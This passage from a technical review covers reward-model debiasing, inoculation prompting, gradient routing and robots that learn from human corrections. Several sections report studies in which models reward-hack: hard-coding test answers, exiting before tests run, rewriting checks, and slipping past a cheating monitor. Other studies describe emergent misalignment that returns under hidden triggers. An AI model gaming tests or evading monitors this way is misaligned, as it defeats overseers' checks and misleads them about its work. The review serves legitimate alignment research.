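*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* changes how a reward model scores answers without retraining it. The researchers used 500 benchmark examples to find the neurons whose activity most closely tracked five countable features, such as length and the overlap between an answer's words and the question's. They then fixed those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median activity whenever the model scored an answer. Length can no longer affect the score through those neurons, but it can still do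 so through others.

The benchmark RM-Bench tests how well such corrections work by presenting each answer in several styles, from short to long with formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy pairs, and the wrong answer does in Hard pairs, so a reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both. The researchers compared their method with a fixed length penalty and with the fitted length curve that *Reward Bias Substitution* retested. They then used each version of a 2-billion-parameter reward model to label data for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO.

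| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Policy's average answer, in characters | Policy's win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 2,193 | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 1,571 | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| Fitted length curve | 69.5% | 67.0% | 2,119 | 47.6% | 39.8% |
| Neurons fixed at median | 86.2% | 47.6% | 2,201 | 50.1% | 41.9% |

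Fixing neurons improved both win rates, whereas the length penalty raised one and lowered the other. But it barely narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard pairs, and the policy's answers did not get shorter. There may have been no trade-off largely because the correction was small. With the same reward model and a different policy, Gemma-2-9B, the win rate was slightly lower after the correction (56.6% against 57.2%).

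The fitted curve overcorrected a second, 7-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 49.8% to 80.1% and accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 59.6%, so a preference for rich style had become a preference for plain style. Average accuracy across the benchmark was 71.3% both before and after.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Corrections at scoring time don't change the reward model's weights. Retraining can also shift credit inside the model, because the features all learn from the same prediction error. If correct answers are always both long and full of bullet points, the simple learner from earlier sections gives correctness, length and bullet points a third of the credit each. Without length, the other two get half each, so bullet points gain as much credit as correctness does.

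Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, retrain a reward model on the same preference pairs with different weights. They choose the weights by estimating each pair's susceptibility, which is how much the model's error on a benchmark would change if that pair counted for slightly more. To estimate it, they sample many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fit the training data. If the copies with a lower loss on a particular pair also tend to have a lower loss on the benchmark, giving that pair more weight should help. In symbols, the susceptibility of benchmark loss φ to pair z is

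χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

where ℓ_z is the loss on that pair, L is the average loss over all the pairs, and the covariance runs across the copies. The researchers then specify how they want the losses to change, in this case up on RM-Bench's Easy pairs and down on its Hard pairs, and solve for the smallest set of weight changes predicted to achieve it. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, and for those they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

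They applied this to Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 preference pairs. Over five seeds, accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the overall average barely changed. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. The same weights also worked on smaller and larger Gemma models, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Hard pairs by only 2.8 points.

The stable average hid a serious side effect. RM-Bench includes safety-related requests that a model should answer. The wrong response to these is a refusal, which is usually short. After the reward model learned to give length less credit, its accuracy in preferring the helpful answer to the refusal fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy pairs of this kind.

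Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. The pairs' average weight had dropped to 0.27. These pairs were evidence for length, but also evidence that refusing was the wrong response. When they reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained, the loss on the affected requests shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard pairs remained.

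They also tried weights based only on the two answers' difference in length, scaled to match their own weights. This model scored higher on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, so it had overcorrected, and it lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2. Susceptibilities evidently carry information that length doesn't. A second version of the method, which set a separate target for each kind of task, avoided most of the damage on safety requests, but gained less on Hard pairs (10.2 points) and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

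The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is an independent test. They didn't train a policy on the corrected reward model. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end B200 GPUs.

### Refitting the reward as the policy changes

All of these corrections produce a reward that stays fixed while the policy trains on it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) keeps updating the reward. It trains a simple classifier to tell the policy's answers from example answers by a stronger model, GPT-5.1. The classifier uses eight features, including length, topic, and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The more an answer resembles the examples, the higher its reward.

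The classifier, frozen after its first fit, had positive weights on length. During reinforcement learning, answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on the examples grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the examples averaged 532. By then, the classifier almost always scored the trained model's answers as more like the examples than the examples themselves. A judge model preferred the trained model to the original Qwen model in 58.1% of comparisons, excluding ties.

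When the researchers instead refitted the classifier on the policy's recent answers, with length still among the eight features, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. Without length as a feature, the frozen and refitted rewards had similar win rates (83.7% and 84.6%), so refitting mattered mainly when length was included.

A classifier with one feature shows why refitting works. If the examples and the policy's answers have the same spread in length, s, the best weight on length is

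w = (m_E − m_π) / s²

where m_E is the average length of the examples and m_π that of the policy's answers. Suppose the examples average 500 tokens and s is 200, and measure length in hundreds of tokens. When the policy averages 400 tokens, the weight is 0.25 and longer answers earn more. At 500 the weight is zero, and at 700 it is −0.5, so the reward starts to push length back down. A frozen classifier would keep the 0.25 however long the answers became. Refitting therefore supplies what the learner in the first section needed, which is examples where length and quality come apart, and it does so for the answers the policy is currently writing.

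### Which corrections escape the argument

The theorem about test sets applies to every correction here that relies on benchmark accuracy, whether or not it targets a named feature. The studies differ in how much they measured after training a policy.

| Correction | Policy training | Quality of the policy's answers | Features reported for the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty in GRPO | Reinforcement learning | TriviaQA and MMLU accuracy | Length, confidence, sycophancy |
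| CausalRM | Reinforcement learning | Final-answer accuracy, judge's win rate | None in the main results |
| Neurons fixed at median | DPO | Judge's win rates and ratings | Length |
| Susceptibility reweighting | None | Not measured | Not measured |
| Refitted reward | Reinforcement learning | Judge's win rate | Length, and overall distance from the examples across eight features |

CausalRM's mathematics result shows that the true reward improved, which rules out harmful substitution on that task. It doesn't show whether the policy also became more confident or changed its style in other ways. For susceptibility reweighting, the question remains open until someone trains a policy on the corrected model. The refusals show that a correction aimed at style can disturb a different judgement before any policy is trained.

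Refitting is the strongest candidate for an exception to the argument, because it measures the reward's features on the policy's current answers throughout training. If the policy exploits one of the eight features, the next fit can reduce the credit for it. But in refitted runs that began from the fine-tuned model, the policy's answers ended up further from the examples across the eight features taken together, even though length stayed under control. The win rate also depends on a single judge model, which may have style preferences. Refitting also wouldn't catch a habit like the creature words, since none of the eight features measures them.

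## Can training keep an unwanted feature from earning credit?

A length penalty takes credit away from a feature that the training data favour. Several newer methods try to stop the feature from earning that credit. During training, the developer supplies the unwanted feature from another source, such as an instruction in the prompt, and removes that source afterwards. Suppose every training answer is correct but flattering. If the prompt tells the model to flatter the user, the flattery is already predictable, and most of the remaining error concerns correctness. Similarly, in Kamin's blocking experiment, the noise already predicted the shock, so little error remained from which the rats could learn about the light.

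### The reward as a sum of concepts

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put several of these methods into one framework. They start from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, π₀·exp(r/β)/Z, and assume that the reward adds up scores for separate concepts, such as helpfulness, formality or flattery. Then

log π*(y) = log π₀(y) + (1/β)·Σ log cᵢ(y) + K

where cᵢ(y) is the score a classifier would give answer y for concept i, and K is the same for every answer to a prompt. Training favours answers that score well on any concept in the sum, including spurious ones.

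The remedy is to "explain away" the unwanted concept, much as a sprinkler explains away wet ground as evidence of rain. Suppose the data favour a policy whose odds of flattering the user are eight times the starting policy's. If a training prompt already multiplies the odds by eight, training has nothing to add. If the prompt only doubles them, training has to supply the remaining factor of four. Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways of doing this:

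- Inoculation prompting adds a request for the concept to the training prompt.
- Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal state that makes the concept more likely.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward, as a length penalty does.
- Data filtering removes the examples, or the individual tokens, in which the concept accounts for the preference.

To test them, the researchers planted five traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality, overconfidence, and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote the example answers for 5% of the prompts in Dolci, an open training dataset. For another stage of training, they wrote new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts, with the trait only in the chosen answer. These changes were enough to teach the model every trait, and goblins appeared in half its answers to one set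 of benchmark prompts.

Prompting, steering and reward shaping all reduced the traits fairly consistently. Token filtering, which deletes the words that express a trait and trains on the rest, did worse on the broad traits. The goblin trait appears in particular words, but formality and overconfidence run through the whole answer, so the model still learns them from the remaining words. The researchers didn't test filtering whole examples, because removing every planted example would have restored the ordinary training run.

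### Finding the concepts first

In ordinary data, the developer doesn't know which concepts are unwanted. Bhalla and colleagues look for them by running a sparse autoencoder over the chosen and rejected answers, grouping features that tend to be active together, and testing which groups distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. They also do this separately for different kinds of prompt. If refusals are more common in chosen answers, for example, it matters whether the requests refused are dangerous or harmless.

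The differences in the data predicted how Llama's answers changed after DPO, with an R² of 0.9 in the overall analysis and 0.58 in the prompt-specific one. Many of the prompt-specific patterns came from about 0.1% of the data. The audit found pairs in Dolci that favoured complying with unsafe requests, and the model did resist harmful requests less well after DPO. Other pairs favoured flattering replies to speculative physics, or replies on sensitive topics that included links, almost all of which turned out to be invented.

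Removing these habits was harder than removing planted ones. In models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones. The researchers left inoculation prompting out of that test because they couldn't get consistent improvements from it. For each of four rarer behaviours, the best intervention reduced the average rate, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Because the model was already sycophantic before it saw the preference pairs, an intervention on those pairs could prevent little of its sycophancy.

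The framework also assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. When the researchers targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, the model usually used fewer tables, emoji and em dashes too. This side effect was welcome, but a similar one could remove something useful. Subtracting the reward for one concept can't stop that concept from spreading alongside another that still earns reward, as creature words can spread with playfulness.

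### Requesting the unwanted trait

Of the four methods, inoculation prompting has been tested most directly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers also uses Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. The researchers then added "You always speak in Spanish" to the system prompt of every training example and left it out at test time. The resulting model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When they instead requested capitals in the training prompt, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

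The same team applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, becomes broadly misaligned and may, for instance, promote anti-human views. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this effect for three datasets, one of which contained only harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the prompt.

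A separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on four tasks, one of which involves a spurious feature much like length. In that task, Llama 3 8B Instruct learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored 2 or less. The test reviews reversed this correlation. Instructing the model in the training prompt to rate ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation.

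Qwen-2-7B was trained on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. After training with prompts that requested such programs, the model wrote more correct solutions and fewer hard-coded ones than after training on the same programs without the request.

Inoculation prompting is sensitive to wording. On a task where the training data taught a model to agree with users about mathematics, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Removing an unwanted behavior also doesn't teach the desired one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt this mathematics benchmark to prevent shortcuts and found that inoculation rarely led models to correct the user's mistake.

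### How a request reduces the pressure to learn

Fine-tuning on example answers makes each answer more probable given its prompt. Let b be the model's general tendency to show a trait and w the effect of the training prompt, so that the trait appears with probability p = σ(b + w). On an answer that shows the trait, gradient descent changes both weights by

η·(1 − p)

The prompt and the general tendency are updated from the same error, as the noise and the light are in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Suppose b starts at −4, so the trait appears in 2% of answers, and training stops when it appears in 98% of answers under the training prompt.

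| Training prompt | Trait under that prompt before training | Change in general tendency b | Trait without the prompt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | +8 | 98% |
| Unrelated sentence (w starts at 0) | 2% | +4 | 50% |
| Weak request (w starts at 4) | 50% | +2 | 12% |
| Strong request (w starts at 8) | 98% | 0 | 2% |

A strong request for the unwanted behaviour blocks learning about the general tendency, and a weak request blocks part of it. Stronger requests should therefore protect better, which fits the results of Wichers and colleagues. They measured how often each candidate prompt produced the unwanted behaviour before training and compared this with how well the prompt prevented the behaviour after training. The correlations in four settings were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90.

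Tan and colleagues tracked learning in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. With the Spanish request in place during training, the probability of capitalised English answers under a neutral prompt rose quickly to nearly 1, while the probability of ordinary Spanish answers soon levelled off. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) supplied the trait through extra weights instead of a prompt. Training on the task then began with a lower loss, as the explanation predicts.

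In the closest match to Kamin's two phases, Tan and colleagues first taught the model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals under one name or the other. Training with "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as training with a direct request for Spanish, but had no such effect on a model that hadn't first learned about Bob. Training with "You are Alice" suppressed capitals less well than a direct request for capitals, which Tan and colleagues don't explain.

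A request can also elicit the trait more often than it appears in the training answers. If only half of those answers show the trait but the prompt produces it 98% of the time, the average error is 0.5 − 0.98, or −0.48, and training pushes both weights down. In the example, b would end at −6 and the trait would appear in 0.25% of unprompted answers, fewer than before training. One member of the project gave a similar explanation in the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the work of Wichers and colleagues. They said the prompt makes the model's behavior worse than the behavior in the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a general tendency to cheat.

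One result doesn't fit the simple version. None of the requests Wichers and colleagues tried made Qwen-2-7B hard-code answers before training, probably because it hadn't been tuned to follow instructions, yet they still worked far better than unrelated sentences. A relevant sentence may be easier for the network to connect with the behaviour. The prompt would then have a higher learning rate and get most of the shared credit as training proceeds. This would be overshadowing, as when a loud noise overshadows a dim light in conditioning.

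### The conditionalisation objection

In the table, a sentence that has nothing to do with the trait still halves it. The sentence appears in every training example, so it shares the credit with the general tendency, and its share disappears when the developer removes the sentence. If real models behave like this, an experimenter could mistake the effect of any fixed prompt for the effect of requesting a trait.

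Riché and Warncke (2026) make this objection in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They call a trait conditionalised when a model shows it much more strongly when some pattern from training is present than when it is absent. They argue that true inoculation mainly affects the requested trait, while conditionalisation ties everything the model learns, including wanted traits, to the prompt. They repeated and extended seven published set-ups, training with requests for the unwanted trait, with irrelevant facts (one begins "Honey never spoils") and with thousands of rewordings of each request.

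In one set-up, a model learned to answer in playful French, with French as the trait to keep. Irrelevant sentences suppressed some of what the model learned, and a fixed request for playfulness suppressed both traits. The example above predicts this, because a request for playfulness is unrelated to French. The same effect could explain why Tan and colleagues' request for Spanish weakened GPT-4.1's learning of capitals.

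Rewording the request thousands of ways brought most of the French back, presumably because no single wording appeared often enough to earn much credit. In most of the other set-ups, though, rewording also brought back the unwanted trait. Part of the original suppression may have been conditionalisation, or the reworded requests may have worked less well as requests. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

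Changing the system prompt even slightly, from Qwen's default in training to "You are a helpful assistant" in testing, reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code. An unrelated prompt can therefore make a treatment look more effective than it is, simply because the test differs from the training.

A prompt that requests exactly what the training data shows can make selective learning hard to test. For example, the wanted trait might be giving bad medical advice and the unwanted trait broad misalignment. If the prompt requests bad medical advice, the model already does what the data requires, so its loss has little room to fall and it learns little. The absence of misalignment then doesn't show that it learned only the wanted trait.

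*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports mixed evidence in its summary table. Irrelevant prompts had a strong or moderate effect in most set-ups, an inconclusive one in the coding set-up, and the opposite effect with Spanish and capitals, making both traits generalise better. Most results come from a single training run per condition. Riché and Warncke conclude that when inoculation works well, it mainly involves a genuine effect on the unwanted trait, and that conditionalisation accounts for a share of the result that varies by set-up.

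### Telling the two mechanisms apart

The obvious control is a prompt of similar form that doesn't mention the trait. Tan and colleagues compared their request for subtly faulty code with a closely matching placebo that left out the fault, and only the request greatly reduced emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also compared requests with placebos, in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong requests cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, a larger reduction than placebos gave.

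Another test is to restore the training prompt. If the prompt has merely become a switch that turns on everything the model learned, the model should behave at least as badly with the prompt as a model trained on the same data without one. A commenter on *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, a page of short online posts, describes such an experiment by Alex Cloud. The model was not generally misaligned without its training prompt, but with the prompt it was more misaligned than a model trained without inoculation. A random string used as the training prompt worked about as well. The commenter calls this "fake" inoculation. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, however, some protection remained when the prompt was present, which a simple switch doesn't explain.

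A switch should also hide the narrow behaviour, yet Tan and colleagues' models wrote insecure code without the prompt. This is weaker evidence against a switch than it seems, because the researchers tested the code on tasks like the training data and the misalignment on very different questions. A switch might first suppress behaviour on questions unlike the training data. Riché and Warncke therefore suggest adding unrelated prompts as an extra baseline and using different system prompts for the baseline, the treated model and the test.

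Both mechanisms can operate in one model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models that had learned insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. They looked safe on the standard test but misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. Riché, Tan and colleagues found that prompts which negate the inoculation prompt, copy its structure or share its keywords can also bring the trait back. A developer who evaluates a model only with ordinary prompts can therefore miss a trait it still has.

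*Stratified* inoculation narrows the trigger by adding clean examples, which show only the wanted behaviour, under prompts that don't request the unwanted one. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes this for datasets where removing every mixed example would leave too little to learn from. In the two-weight example, the clean answers would directly raise the general tendency towards the wanted trait and penalise the unwanted trait wherever it appeared unrequested.

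### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a request for bad behaviour also changes which answers the policy tries. If the policy cheats with probability p and cheating earns g more reward than an honest attempt, the covariance formula gives the push towards cheating as

p·(1 − p)·g

A prompt that raises cheating from 1% to 10% makes the training push toward cheating about nine times as strong. Most of the learning is still to come, and it will be split between the prompt and the general tendency to cheat. Only a prompt that produces cheating almost every time leaves little to learn. This suggests why protection could be partial, and why an inoculation prompt can speed up reward hacking.

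Results for inoculation prompting vary widely. Riché, Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that it cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a similar effect with Llama-3.3-70B, which they trained on coding problems with incorrect tests so that it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The models learned to cheat with or without an inoculation prompt, which called reward hacking acceptable. Those trained without the prompt also became more misaligned on tests such as whether they would frame a colleague, while those trained with it scored much like models that had never cheated. However, Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit.

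Before reinforcement learning, they also tried to teach the model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented it that way. The model then endorsed the idea, even when challenged, but became more misaligned after reinforcement learning than models trained without the documents (scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36). The model's stated view of cheating is evidently not enough to determine which features earn credit.

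Mallen, a co-author of the paper by Wichers and colleagues, suggests why a general prompt can work in reinforcement learning when fine-tuning often needs a specific one. If a well-behaved policy cheats when the prompt permits cheating, it probably cheats because of the prompt, so the update is likely to strengthen the link between the prompt and the cheating. In fine-tuning, the answers come from elsewhere. A prompt that requests hard-coded tests doesn't explain an insult in the same answer, so the model may learn to insult people in general. By the same argument, recontextualisation, which samples answers under an honest prompt and then trains on them under a permissive one, should be less reliable. The policy cheated without permission, so it isn't obvious that the update would credit the permission. In Mallen's post, this is still an untested hypothesis.

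In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent a model from cheating. Qwen3-8B played an arithmetic game in which it returned both a solution and the program that checks it, so it could earn full reward by rewriting the check. Without intervention, it did this on most attempts. Inoculation prompting and steering reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Penalising answers in which a monitor detected a trivial check stopped the model from writing trivial checks, but on about 26% of attempts it then removed one of the game's rules from the check, which the monitor couldn't detect.

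### Putting the trait in a removable part

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new weights to the model. When a monitor flags an answer as cheating, training on that answer updates only the first set. Other answers update both sets. After training, the researchers delete the first set. The monitor affects which weights get updated but not the reward, so the model gains nothing from avoiding the monitor. In the arithmetic game, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and almost never afterward. Its success rate at the honest game was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

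The method works only if some of the cheating that the monitor flags resembles the cheating it misses. Undetected cheats still update both sets of weights, but Ward and colleagues suggest several reasons why the kept weights may learn little from them. The policy may not need to find another trick while the detected one still earns reward. The deletable weights may also make all cheating more likely, which leaves a smaller error for the kept weights to learn from. This second reason is also given for inoculation prompting, but the researchers have only limited evidence for it. In a version of the game where only half the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

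Riché, Tan and colleagues' inoculation adapters come closer to Kamin's procedure. They first train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on examples of the unwanted trait alone, and freeze it. They then train a second adapter on the real task with the first attached, and deploy only the second. The first adapter can supply a trait that no prompt would produce. In one test, all the training answers were French text in a cipher that the model couldn't write on request. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher. With the frozen adapter attached, the model learned to answer in French but didn't reliably learn the cipher.

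The adapters left fewer unexpected triggers than prompts did in the three set-ups that tested for them. On average across all nine set-ups, the adapter version that suppressed unwanted traits most strongly kept less of the wanted traits than prompting or steering did. Adapter versions that kept more of the wanted traits left more triggers. The averages have wide confidence intervals, so it isn't clear how much better adapters are overall. Steering worked better than prompting on traits that the model wouldn't show on request, succeeding in two of three such tests.

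An inoculation prompt can be removed at deployment if users can't type it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) invent a new token and train only its entries in the vocabulary, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait. That token serves as the whole inoculation prompt, and the deployed model doesn't include it. After stratified inoculation against reckless sports advice, typing the English request made 32% of a Qwen model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 0.1% with the invented token.

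The invented token hides the trait without erasing it, and the trait returns if someone restores the token. The token also needs training to give it a meaning. When the researchers skipped that training and gave the token the same starting values as the word "thing", typing "thing" brought the trait back almost as strongly as the token did in two of three models. The full method failed on sycophancy and harassment. On the sports task, deleting the trait with GRAFT contained it better but removed more of the wanted behaviour. Gemma still added historical background, which the researchers wanted to preserve, in 13% of its answers after GRAFT and in 89% after training with the invented token.

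### How far the comparison with blocking holds

In all these methods, two possible sources of a single trait compete for credit. The prompt, vector or adapter corresponds to Kamin's noise, and the model's general tendency corresponds to the light. In a reward model, two properties of the answer, length and correctness, compete to predict one score. If length blocks correctness, the misplaced credit keeps affecting scores after training, because length is also present in every new answer. A developer who uses an inoculation prompt removes the blocking cue before deployment, so the model has to rely on its general tendency, which training strengthened little.

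Kamin removed the noise only to test what his rats had learned about the light. The rats still associated the noise with the shock, so hearing it again would have frightened them. An inoculated model can similarly keep the trait, and ordinary users may bring it out by writing something that resembles the missing prompt. Deleting an adapter or invented token makes the original cue harder to reproduce, but it doesn't undo any general tendency the model learned before the cue accounted for the whole trait. This is why some models still show the trait with no prompt.

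## Which feature was a human correction about?

Inoculation prompting is useful when the developer already knows which feature should get no credit. A learner that infers a person's objective from their behaviour has to work out which feature mattered to that person, often from a single action that changed several features. This problem is easy to study in robots because researchers choose the features and can measure them.

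Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to a table. It holds the cup too high, so the person sitting beside it pushes the arm down. The push also moves the cup closer to the person and tilts it a little. The person cared only about the height, but the robot can't tell that from the push alone.

### From a push to a change in weights

The usual robot controller yields to a push and then returns to its original path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat the push as evidence about what the person wants. Their robot scores a path ξ by adding up its features:

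R(ξ) = w₁·Φ₁(ξ) + w₂·Φ₂(ξ) + …

where Φᵢ is the total amount of feature i along the path and wᵢ is its weight. The robot follows the path that scores highest under its current weights. When someone pushes, it bends that path in the direction of the push, keeps the two ends fixed, and assumes that the person wanted the bent path. Let ΔΦᵢ be the amount of feature i on the bent path minus the amount on the planned one.

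The robot also assumes that people push towards paths they prefer and avoid needless effort. After an approximation that makes the calculation quick enough to run during the task, the log-probability of the push is Σ wᵢ·ΔΦᵢ minus a cost for effort that doesn't depend on the weights. On its own, this would favour ever larger weights, so the robot subtracts Σ (wᵢ − ŵᵢ)²/2α, which keeps the new weights near the current estimates ŵᵢ. The slope of the total with respect to wᵢ is ΔΦᵢ − (wᵢ − ŵᵢ)/α. Setting it to zero gives the all-at-once update:

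wᵢ = ŵᵢ + α·ΔΦᵢ

Every feature that the push increased gains weight, and every feature that it decreased loses weight.

This is a reward model's update for a pair of answers, with the planned path as the rejected answer and the bent path as the chosen one, but without the error term. The approximation makes the log-probability linear in the weights, so credit doesn't shrink as the robot's predictions improve. Instead, the updates stop when the path looks right and the person stops pushing. If the robot already keeps the cup low for an unrelated reason, nobody pushes it down, and the weight on height never changes. The timing of corrections is therefore evidence too, as *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) argues.

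### Crediting one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues' alternative assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. If that feature is i, an ideal push should change the features in the direction Jᵢ, which is how they would change if wᵢ increased slightly and the robot replanned its path. The robot treats a push as more probable under feature i when the push's feature change, ΔΦ, aligns better with Jᵢ, and it picks the feature with the largest |Jᵢ·ΔΦ|.

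Calculating Jᵢ during the task is too slow, so the researchers assume that raising one weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then finds the feature that the push changed most, updates that feature's weight by α·ΔΦᵢ, and leaves the other weights unchanged. This is a crude form of explaining away, since one intended change accounts for the push and the robot treats the remaining changes as accidents.

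For example, suppose the two features are how low the cup is and how near it is to the person, with α = 0.5. The person wants weights of 0.5 on lowness and 0 on nearness, and both weights start at 0.

| Push | Change in lowness | Change in nearness | All-at-once weights (lowness, nearness) | One-at-a-time weights (lowness, nearness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0 |
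| 2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40, 0 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0 |
| 4, to undo the nearness | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.45, 0 | not needed |

After three pushes, the robot that updates all its feature weights at once has learned to bring hot coffee towards the person. The fourth push corrects this but also lifts the cup slightly, so the robot reduces its weight on keeping the cup low, and the person has to push again.

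With a clumsier push, the one-at-a-time robot does worse than the all-at-once robot. If the person lowers the cup by 0.2 and accidentally brings it 0.3 nearer, the one-at-a-time robot gives all the credit to nearness, while the all-at-once robot at least raises both weights. The one-at-a-time robot's choice also depends on units, as credit for length did when the learner counted in hundreds of words. If it measured nearness on a scale that tripled the numbers, it would choose nearness on each of the first three pushes. Losey and colleagues rescale their features to be equally sensitive.

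One simulated person tended to pull the cup towards their own body while lowering it. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 time steps on average, and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56. The two robots behaved identically with a simulated person who pushed perfectly.

### What happened with real people

In Losey and colleagues' first user study, ten people corrected a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high, or over a laptop. When the robot learned from their corrections, people used less force and spent less time correcting it than when it only yielded, and its paths were closer to the desired ones (p < 0.0001 for each). They also rated the learning robot as understanding them better (5.1 against 1.7 on a seven-point scale), but as no more predictable. Each task had only one weight to learn, so the study couldn't test how to divide credit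 among features.

The second study had twelve participants. The robot's objective put weights on the length of its path, the cup's height and the cup's angle. In one task only the height weight was wrong, and in the other the height and angle weights were both wrong. The researchers set the true weights themselves, showed participants the desired path, and told them which update rule the robot was using.

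When both weights were wrong, one-at-a-time learning ended with weights closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001) and a better final path. When only the height weight was wrong, the one-at-a-time robot kept the cup's angle closer to what it should be, but it learned the height significantly worse than the all-at-once robot did (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues don't establish why, but clumsy pushes like the one above are a plausible reason. If a push meant to lower the cup changes its angle more than its height, the rule updates only the angle's weight.

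One-at-a-time learning made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. However, they used about as much force and time with it as with the other robot. The rule seems to reduce accidental learning reliably, with some drawback when there is only one thing to teach.

Some corrections also make sense only together. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carried a bag of groceries to the wrong spot. A person could push only one arm at a time, so the first push towards the right spot squeezed or stretched the bag until a second push moved the other arm. Taken alone, the first push suggests that the person doesn't mind squashing the groceries.

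Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of pushes. They add up the reward of each path it produces, with later paths counting more, and subtract the effort of pushing. They then compare that total with the highest total that someone with the same weights could have achieved. In a test with nine people, the robot had to choose among three candidate sets of weights. It chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 53% when it used only the final path and 31%, about what guessing would give, when it treated every push as independent. One-at-a-time learning also judges each push on its own, so it would presumably have trouble too.

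### When the feature isn't on the list

Both update rules assign credit only to features the robot already has. Suppose its list includes the cup's height but not its angle, and the person twists the arm to hold the cup upright, which also lowers the cup a little. The robot then infers that the person wanted the cup lower, because it has no other feature to credit. One-at-a-time learning makes the same mistake more strongly.

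Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its features explain the push. Their test is efficiency. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down, while someone who wants it upright will waste a lot of effort if we judge the push only by how much it lowered the cup. The robot's confidence is

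β = k / (2λ·(|u|² − |u*|²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of joints, and λ is the weight on effort.

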